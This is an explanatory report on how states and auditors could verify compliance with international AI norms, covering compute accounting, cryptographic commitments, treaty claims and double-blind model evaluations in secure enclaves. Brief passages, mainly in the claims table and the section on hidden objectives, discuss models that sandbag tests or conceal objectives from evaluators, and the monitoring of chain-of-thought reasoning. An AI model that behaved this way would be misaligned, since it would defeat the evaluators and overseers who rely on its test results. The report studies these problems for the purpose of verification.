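# Verifying compliance with international AI norms: what to check, with which tools, and who can trust the result

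## What is an assurance mechanism for AI, and why is one wanted?

An assurance mechanism for AI is a set of procedures and equipment that lets one party check whether another is following an agreed rule about AI. The parties may be governments, AI companies, auditors or customers, and some of them will be rivals. Suppose two countries agree that no company in either will release a powerful AI model until it has passed a certain safety test. Each government can inspect its own companies but can't readily inspect the other's, and no company will hand its model to a foreign inspector who might copy it. The mechanism would have to produce evidence that both governments believe while keeping the model, and often the test itself, secret. No two states run such a mechanism today, though engineers have built and tried several of the parts.

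The field takes its terms partly from arms control and partly from cryptography. A *norm* is a rule or expectation about AI that several states or organisations have accepted, whether or not it is legally binding. *Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system or organisation meets a stated requirement. *Verification* is narrower and means checking whether a specific claim of compliance is true. The *prover* is the party whose compliance is in question, and the *verifier* is the party checking it. In a treaty between rivals, each state would be both prover and verifier.

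Definitions of verification vary slightly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) defines it as showing one actor that another is complying with rules both have agreed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it more broadly, as covering any relevant claim about how someone built or used an advanced AI system, such as how much computing it used or how it scored on a safety test. The broader definition is useful because parties can start exchanging evidence about such facts before they have agreed on any rule.

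Verification is also separate from writing a rule and from enforcing it. Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US committee that screens foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and "monitorable and enforceable". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies the same test to a voluntary accord of September 2026. Its signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls, and Martin objects that such words are unfalsifiable. The objection is serious for anyone designing inspections, because no instrument can detect a breach of a statement about what a company believes. Even when a verifier proves a violation beyond doubt, the violation may go unpunished because nobody has the power or the will to act.

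In a few designs, checking and enforcement overlap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and firms that rent out computing power refuse to serve anyone who has not done so, which makes the check and the sanction a single step.

### Models, chips and data centres

A modern AI model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *training*, a program produces these weights by feeding the model huge amounts of text or other data and adjusting the numbers step by step to improve its predictions. *Inference* is running the finished model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training a leading model is very expensive, but anyone who copies the resulting file of weights can run the model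 without paying for the training, which is why developers often keep weights secret.

Both activities run on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and the fast cabling that lets the chips work together. People in the field call the chips' computing power "compute".

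Compute gets so much attention because the model itself is hard to judge. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything to an outsider. Chips are easier to deal with because they are physical objects that can be counted and withheld, and a large cluster of them is difficult to hide. The board says that the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, and that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

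Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a human inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A rack of chips training a forbidden model looks much like a rack answering customers' questions. The field therefore relies heavily on cryptography, and on one modest device in particular.

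### Fingerprints, signatures and commitments

A *cryptographic hash function* is a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, which is widely used, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same fingerprint, and even the smallest change to the file yields a very different one. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to recover an arbitrary file from its SHA-256 fingerprint, or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

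Suppose a developer finishes a safety report in March but does not want to show it to anyone before the product launch in September. The verifier worries that the developer will quietly improve the report in the meantime. So in March the developer computes the report's hash and hands over only those 64 characters. When the developer reveals the report in September, the verifier runs the same public function on the file and compares the two hashes. If the developer has changed even a single digit, they will differ.

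This is a *commitment*, but as described, it lets the verifier guess the contents of a file when there are few possibilities. If the whole file were the word "passed" or "failed", the verifier could hash both words in March and see which one matched. To make guessing infeasible, the prover puts a long random number *r* in front of the message *m* and hands over H(*r*, *m*), the hash of the two together, keeping *r* secret until the reveal. Cryptographers call such a commitment *hiding*, because the verifier learns nothing about the contents before the reveal, and *binding*, because the prover cannot change them later.

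A *digital signature* ties a file to a person or a machine. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a tag for the file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the tag matches that file and key. If the developer in the example signs its March fingerprint, it cannot later deny having sent it, and the verifier cannot claim to have received a different one.

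None of this makes the report true, because a developer can commit to a false report in March. It might also prepare ten versions, commit to each of them and open the most flattering one, unless the rules allow only one commitment per model. The difficult part is therefore connecting the record to what really happened. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) sketches one way to do this. The prover's own hardware generates commitments while the computation is running. Later, inside a data centre that both sides oversee, the verifier's code checks that the data the prover brings match those commitments and obey the rules. The verifier then relies on the prover's hardware instead of the prover's word, which is progress only if the verifier has reason to trust that hardware.

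### The problem of one-sided restraint

The main reason to want an assurance mechanism is that a party that keeps a rule while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off than if there had been no rule. If a state delays a dangerous line of research for a year and its rival does too, the delay may be well worth the lost progress. But if the rival only pretends to delay, the honest state has given it a lead, possibly a military one.

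Two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint can each refuse it because they suspect the other will cheat. Let *b* be what a state gains when both sides hold back, compared with neither doing so, and let *c* be what it loses by holding back alone. If the state puts the chance of secret cheating at *p*, it gains on average from restraint only when (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*, or equivalently when *p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss from being cheated is nine times the gain from mutual restraint, a suspicion above 10% is enough to make the state refuse. This calculation is crude and leaves out what the state might gain by cheating.

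Verification lowers *p* because a party that expects detection has less reason to cheat. It also lowers *c* because a violation discovered after a month does less damage than one discovered after two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists detection and deterrence among the purposes of verification, along with allowing an honest party to demonstrate its honesty.

Both sides in the current rivalry appear to think *c* is large. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, who warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead, in an essay that also called for a slowdown. Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. If a government would rather race even when it is certain that its rival has stopped, no inspection will change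 its mind. Verification helps governments that would accept a limit if they could be sure of the other side, and how many such governments there are is a political question.

Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that moving money and computing power from capability to safety makes business sense only when an extra dollar of safety work brings in as much as an extra dollar of capability work. A firm that suspects its competitors of skimping on safety has a strong incentive to skimp too.

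### Who else wants evidence

Firms have another reason to want an assurance mechanism, because an accident at one company, wherever it happened, could endanger the prospects of all of them. Harack compares this to the nuclear industry's experience of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Firms would also save money if one body of evidence could satisfy several regulators.

Auditors produce assurance for others but first need evidence themselves. Developers generally give them black-box access, meaning that they can put questions to a model and read the answers but cannot examine its weights or training data. Auditors would like more access, but they also need to keep some of their own tests secret. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass.

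Most countries have no frontier AI industry and will buy AI services from abroad. As customers, they will want to know whether the model they are using is the one the auditors tested, and whether the supplier keeps their citizens' data. Harack suggests that exporters could sell services that provably retain no data. But a small importing state has little leverage to demand its own inspections, so it will often have to rely on someone else's. Members of the public depend on others even more, since few could interpret a signed log from a data centre. They need a plain published finding from an institution they have grounds to trust.

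A rival power needs assurance that is much harder to supply. A customer worries about carelessness and commercial dishonesty, but a rival has to assume that a capable state, with intelligence services and physical control of the building, is trying to deceive it. For example, Harack thinks *confidential computing*, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data while the chip is working on them, is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but that it might be "foolhardy" to bet on it against the United States or China. A rival also has more to check, since a hospital buying a diagnostic system cares about that system, while a rival power cares at least as much about undisclosed data centres. The rival's inspectors are also a threat to the state they inspect, because even the location or capacity of a computing site can reveal something of strategic value.

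### How the field began

The usual starting point is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Miles Brundage and several dozen colleagues published in 2020. AI companies had already issued many ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues asked how developers could make claims that others could check. They grouped the possible mechanisms into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, ranging from outside audits to secure chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board still uses nearly the same division but adds whistleblower protection.

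At first, researchers asked how a company could make its claims credible to the public and its regulators. Over the next few years, they turned to harder technical claims and to how these could be proved to states. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud worked on ways for a developer to prove what data a model was trained on, and in 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued for governing AI through computing power.

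*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and many co-authors, brings much of this together and examines five families of possible agreements. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary, agreements that resemble older deals over sensitive information or dual-use resources are about as verifiable as those deals were. Agreements about how developers build and run AI pose a new problem because checking them may require access to a computation's code and data. The group thinks a system that could do this at scale would take a few years of intense work, and says it is cautiously optimistic.

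For checks built into chips and meant to work between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board found expert estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years, at the optimistic end, to "total impossibility". The experts seem to disagree about whether such checks are feasible at all, as well as about their cost.

### What norms exist in December 2026

So far, there is little for an international mechanism to verify. The US and China, the two leading AI powers, have opened talks. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that an AI dialogue was in place and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok report that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks such a system could work without strategic trust, because it requires only that both sides admit to shared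 vulnerabilities. They also recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Even if the two governments could reach each other, each would learn through this system only what the other chose to report.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Without a text, a verifier cannot tell what would count as a violation, for example whether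 a human who approves forty machine-selected targets in a minute satisfies the rule.

Wider forums have not gone much further. The United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which cannot bind anyone, in July 2026. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

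The most concrete commitments are American and voluntary. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that it covers internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings, and that, according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

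The White House added dates on 3 December, when it posted a list of commitments on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each of the six companies is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

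Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A company can show that it hired an auditor by December 31 by producing the contract. Whether its internal standards have any substance depends on what they contain, which each company apparently decides for itself. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list of deadlines also doesn't entitle foreign governments to see the auditors' findings.

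## What would it have to verify?

Most of what governments want from AI developers is less specific than a promise to hire an auditor by a certain date. Before anyone can choose a verification tool, the parties have to turn the norm into *checkable claims*, statements precise enough for evidence to show whether they are true or false.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows powerful models to be widely deployed only after an evaluation has found their risks to international security manageable. Applied to weapons of mass destruction, the rule might bar developers from widely deploying a powerful model until testers have measured how much it helps with such weapons and a responsible body has judged the risk manageable.

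### From a norm to claims

Almost every word of that sentence needs a definition. "Powerful" could cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A verifier can work with this threshold because reaching it takes a large physical effort. The field uses the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power, and 30,000 of them running at 40% of their top speed would need about three months to reach it.

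"Widely deploy" could mean serving more than a million users. But that would exempt a government that ran the model only for its own intelligence service, so a rival would probably want internal use to count. To define "measured", the parties have to specify a set of tasks, who runs them, and whether the model may use tools such as web search. "Manageable" is a judgement, so the parties can either agree on a maximum score or name a body that decides and signs its decision. A verifier can check the signature and the date, but not whether the body judged wisely.

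With the terms settled, the norm breaks down into five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model: the file with fingerprint F came from the declared training run, which took the declared number of operations | Commitments to the weights and to versions saved during training; a rerun of sampled training steps | Under-report the training, so that the model falls below the threshold |
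| Which test: the agreed version of the test ran on F before release | Fingerprint of the test; a signed and dated log from the machine that ran it | Run an easier version, or train the model on the questions |
| What score: F scored below the limit and the responsible body approved it | Signed result and signed decision | Alter the result, or train the model to do badly on purpose |
| Same model in use: users' answers come from F, with the safeguards that the testers saw | Sampled requests and answers, rerun on F | Test a harmless model and sell a different one |
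| No other model hidden: the prover has no untested powerful model in wide use | A full account of known data centres; a search for unknown ones | Run the untested model at an undeclared site |

Companies usually publish the score, which proves little on its own because it could belong to a different model from the one on sale. Showing that the two models are the same is difficult because developers keep revising their models after release. If the rule requires an exact match of fingerprints, every small revision needs a new test, but if it allows revisions, a developer could pass the test and then train the safeguards away. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the tests at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance, which would at least limit how much a model can change between tests.

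Chinese researchers ask for much the same evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong calls for rigorous evaluation before release and then for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

The claim that no other model is hidden is the hardest to verify because it concerns an absence. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, and they note that the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. But a state that lacks a capability can only prove this by opening up more of its activities until little room remains to hide it. The finite supply of chips helps, because each chip that a verifier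 can tie to a permitted job is one fewer for a forbidden job, although secret chip production would undermine this reasoning.

### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues generalise from such examples with a framework adapted from the one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It starts with declarations. Owners and users of large clusters of AI chips report what they own and what they ran on it, including weights, data and code, through technology meant to keep those secrets from the verifier. Self-reporting does not replace outside verification, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, so the verifier then has to establish four things:

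- The prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims. In the weapons example, F really came out of the declared training run, and the sampled answers really came from F.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires. A perfectly honest prover can fail this check, for instance by openly declaring training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hoping that nobody notices.
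- The declared work accounts for all large-scale use of the known data centres. Otherwise a developer could train a second, undeclared model on the same chips.
- There are no hidden clusters large enough to matter, whether at separate sites, inside known data centres or spread thinly over many places.

These four are enough, because if every declared use obeys the rule and no use goes undeclared, every use obeys the rule. The argument holds only for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end chips over several months. They chose to account for computing rather than electricity, code or data because electricity has too many other uses, and code and data take up too little space for anyone to find.

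A cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false training record, a 90% chance of catching a model that breaks the rule, an 80% chance of noticing unexplained work in a known data centre and a 30% chance of finding a hidden one. A state that wants to break the rule at the least risk will build the hidden data centre, and the regime's chance of catching it is about 30%. If *d*₁ to *d*₄ are the four chances of detection, the strength of the whole is roughly

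*D* = min(*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃, *d*₄).

Raising the 95% to 99% does not change *D*. But adding a second, independent method of finding hidden sites, as effective as the existing one, would raise *D* to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. A government with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on the weakest check, even if another is easier to improve.

The formula is only an approximation. A hidden data centre may cost so much that a cheating state prefers a cheaper but riskier route. A state can also split the violation. If the rule covers jobs that use 10,000 chips or more, a state could divert 6,000 chips in known data centres and hide 5,500 elsewhere, so that each part is below the limit but the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each check, for example half the limit in the rule. Here that would be 5,000 chips, and both parts would exceed it.

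### Which rules are easier to verify?

Baker and colleagues list nine hypothetical rules that their framework could help verify. Four concern safety: regular testing, protective measures during development, protective measures in deployment, and halting work on a model whose risks are unmanageable. The other five would require developers to disclose all their frontier models, give other countries access to a particular model, give them access to the developer's best models, restrict models specialised for military use, or build wider norms such as truthfulness into widely used models. Much of the verification work is the same for all nine, because a verifier must know which models, data and code the prover used before it can test them.

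The rules differ in how many of the four checks they need. If a country has promised its partners access to a particular model, the partners need evidence that the answers they receive come from that model, and hidden data centres don't matter. If it has promised access to its *best* model, they also need to know that it isn't keeping a better one to itself, so they must search for hidden sites too. A promise to halt needs all four checks because it is entirely about what a state is not doing.

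Verifying compliance with rules about chips also means checking several claims. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider US export controls and distinguish where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. A chip can be in an authorised building and rented by a legitimate company, yet still be used to train a forbidden model. They examine methods that could be in place in about a year and suggest that these could also help monitor international agreements.

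Harack and colleagues rate how verifiable five families of agreement are today and would be after five years of serious effort. They rate the regulation of AI separately for data centres and for weapons.

| Family of agreement | Example | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
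| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | Pursue a joint international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to a computing emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Set rules for training and inference | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

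Pooling is easy to verify because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the common resources. With transfers, a recipient can see whether the chips or documents arrived, though it may have to check for hidden alterations. The sender has a harder problem because it can't be sure what the recipient will later do with the chips or documents. It therefore has to find the risk of misuse tolerable, which is the "political limit" on transfers.

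Regulation of data centres gets a "no" today because outsiders can't yet see inside a computation. The "yes" after five years is a forecast that assumes governments pay for the work. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they expect that states could evade the technical checks until the underlying research has made substantial progress. Weapons get the lowest rating because they move, and because armed forces don't want a rival to learn where the weapons are or how they behave.

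How much verification a rule needs depends on how much harm a hidden breach could do. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States spent decades solving the problem of verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. If governments see AI as strategically decisive, they will probably demand at least as much verification as they did for chemical weapons. They would still have to accept some uncertainty. US secretary of state George Shultz, defending a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, testified that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

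### Sample rules for the US and China

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers five sample rules for an agreement between the United States, China and others:

1. Keep models' *chains of thought*, the reasoning they write out on the way to an answer, readable and accurate enough for people to supervise. Avoid designs that reason in a form people can't read.
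2. Report AI systems during and after training, and commit to every saved version.
3. Deploy only systems on an approved list, even inside the company that made them.
4. Ban certain uses, such as fraud, covert influence campaigns and helping unapproved users with dangerous biology.
5. Hold regular summits on AI safety and security.

The summits need no inspectors, because anyone can see whether they took place. Commitments work well for the reporting rule. A verifier could check the approved list by comparing sampled outputs with approved models. The chain-of-thought rule is harder to verify, because someone has to establish that the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

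Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to defend against. The model, the chips and the data centre may all comply with the rules, so only the content of the requests would reveal the violation, not totals such as the number of operations used in training. Cankaya therefore wants a record that can identify every run of an input through a model, and argues that a system able to catch banned uses could also catch unapproved models and secret training. However, the equipment would capture far more sensitive data than a simple limit on training requires, even if the prover keeps the raw records. Cankaya asks whether this is "trying too much".

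Even with complete records, the parties have to agree on what counts as a breach. A fingerprint that fails to match might be the result of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Excusing every mismatch as an accident would let cheats escape detection, but treating every one as a violation would cause so many false alarms that the agreement would collapse. Cankaya proposes running tests beforehand to learn how often innocent errors occur, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice.

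### Three approaches to the evidence

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) also starts by turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary ways to verify them, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. The names suggest that these rely on people with access, on mathematics, and on equipment in and around data centres.

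The weapons-test norm could draw on all three. An auditor could watch the test, a cryptographic proof could show that the recorded score came from the committed model, and monitoring equipment could check that the same model is answering users. But an auditor may see only what the host chooses to show, a proof covers only the computation it describes, and equipment covers only the sites where it is installed. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing before countries can settle on practical arrangements.

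### Small experiments and research ideas

A regime that looks for thousands of chips will miss a violation that needs only a few. Baker and colleagues accept this partly to avoid intruding on small computing clusters and personal computers. Another reason is that methods that sample a prover's work struggle to tell a small violation from noise, so their framework could support a rule that 90% of a model's training data must meet some standard, but not necessarily a rule covering all of it. This gap matters because a frontier model may be dangerous even when only a few people are running it, and narrow military systems may also need little computing.

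Research is even harder to police. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how the research restrictions could be verified. It cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which found that around half of the innovations had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide.

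Scher calls computing on that scale "effectively undetectable". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the evidence for detecting secret facilities comes from a single analysis of sites equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites may turn out to be detectable, but 8 H100s is far below the scale studied.

Restrictions on research could slow the path from an idea to a frontier model, even if they can't stop people from having ideas, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones survive takes much more computing. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, resident auditors and automated code review. Probably tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, which is few enough to monitor. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and Scher notes that they are easy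 to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. On present evidence, a ban on research could make violations rarer and slower, but no verifier could honestly certify that there were none.

### Intentions and hidden objectives

A pledge about intentions is as hard to inspect as the statements of belief in the September accord, and Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that contain only such pledges. Rules about use can also depend on intentions. A security engineer testing a bank's defences and a criminal planning to rob it may send a model the same request and leave identical records, so a verifier would need to know who sent the request and why.

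Claims about the model itself can also be hard to verify. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish claims that tests of a model's behaviour can support from those they can't. Such tests can show that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within a stated range, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

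This weakens the core of the weapons-test norm. Testers can prove that a model can help make a nerve agent by getting a working recipe from it, but if they get none, the model may be either unable to produce one or withholding it. A rule should therefore require that the model "scored below the limit under these conditions", which a verifier can establish, rather than that it "cannot help with weapons".

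Seth and Sankarapu compared seven governance frameworks and found that none consistently matched its demands to the access independent verifiers have. Singapore's AI Verify came closest. It breaks broad principles into tests and questionnaires, so many of its claims are specific enough to check, but it too leaves hidden objectives and deception unresolved. Seth and Sankarapu's ratings depend partly on their own judgement of what access a verifier should expect.

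### Human control

In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes building on that agreement with an official dialogue about military AI. A verifier could do little with the agreement as it stands, because "control" might mean that a person starts the process, approves each step, or can interrupt it.

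The parties could choose a narrower claim, such as that no missile can launch until an officer turns a physical key that software cannot operate. Inspectors could in principle check this, but only if a nuclear power let its rival examine its command system. For conventional weapons, the rule might require a log showing that a named officer approved each target after at least thirty seconds. The log would be easy to check, but the officer could still just wait thirty seconds each time and accept whatever the machine recommended.

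Civilian law has the same weakness. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu observe that the article sets no standard of accuracy and no method for checking. On a permissive reading, a developer can comply by providing a coloured map meant to show which parts of an image or text most influenced the model, even if the map poorly reflects what the model did.

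*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that oversight of military AI needs precise definitions of prohibited capabilities, and that human oversight remains critical until states accept such definitions. But a requirement for human oversight also needs to be defined, so relying on it doesn't avoid the problem of agreeing on definitions.

### When a verified rule misses its purpose

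Officers who approve everything would pass every inspection, and rules that look far more technical can also be met without serving their purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that rules such as "trained with fewer than X operations" or "scores Y on a benchmark" may fail to capture what governments want, which is to prevent harm.

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁶ operations, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could train a model within the cap that would have needed eight times as much computing when the treaty was signed. Even if verifiers counted every operation correctly, the cap would no longer stop developers from building the models it was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues think that no fixed limit on computing can hold back a capability indefinitely. In their view, verifiers can monitor the newest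 capabilities so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before they spread.

Similarly, a limit based on written chemistry questions may be a poor guide to whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure. A better test would fix that, but rivals would have to agree on it, and the party whose model is likely to fail it has a reason to delay.

Where the parties can't target harm precisely, Baker and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds and periodic reassessment. These thresholds also cover harmless work, which gives developers a reason to oppose them. Reassessment is easier if the monitoring equipment can check compliance with a new rule without being modified, and Cankaya makes this a design requirement. The equipment would then have to record more than the current rule needs, and a government would be agreeing to monitoring without knowing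 its future uses.

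## How can outsiders test a model they are not allowed to copy?

A government that accepts a testing rule can't trust the results if a rival's developer tests its own model. But an outside test has to keep both the developer's weights and the tester's questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem and argues that current arrangements handle it badly, especially for the tester.

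Usually the tester sends its questions through the developer's interface, and the developer promises not to keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue that an honest developer can break this promise by accident if stored questions end up in the training data of a later model. That model would then score better without being any safer. The paper cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

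### A test in which neither side sees the other's secret

Trask and colleagues, who work at Google, the non-profit OpenMined and several testing bodies, propose putting both secrets into a computer that neither side can look into. The method depends on a *secure enclave*, a protected area that some processors can set up for a program. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A technician who reads out the memory gets only scrambled data.

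The chip also contains secret numbers set at the factory, which it uses to derive a signing key. It signs the hashes of all the software running in the enclave with this key. The signed statement is called an *attestation*, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the attestation came from a genuine chip.

With only a hash, the tester knows that some fixed program is running but not which one. To find out, the tester compiles the published source code and compares the hashes. The comparison works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file.

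Ideally, both parties would read every line of code before it runs, but the code that runs a model also contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out passages. A tool then checks that the hidden passages call only functions from an agreed list. These functions perform operations such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out of the enclave.

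OpenMined's open-source software, PySyft, manages the exchange. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes its basic workflow: a researcher proposes a question from a distance, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer and learns nothing else about the system. A test with secrets on both sides takes seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester gathers its questions and scoring code.
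2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on rented cloud computers. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a fake version of its secret in the same format, for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material over an encrypted connection.
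6. Each reads the other's code, apart from the blacked-out passages, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they have chosen.

The code review protects the developer as well as the tester. Without it, a dishonest tester could submit scoring code that copies the weights into the result.

### What the pilots achieved

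OpenMined first tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

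On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, the AI auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve set belonging to the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights, and Google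 DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues gives no scores, so it is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety. It also describes where the pilot fell short of the design. Google's engineers found it too hard to rewrite the model's code using only open components, so the tool could not check all of the code against the agreed list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild part of the system software exactly. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

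That last shortcut matters because an enclave protects the user only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against the user. In the pilot, the cloud provider was also the developer under test. AVERI could reasonably accept this because it mainly wanted to keep its questions out of future training data, but a Chinese ministry testing an American model probably could not.

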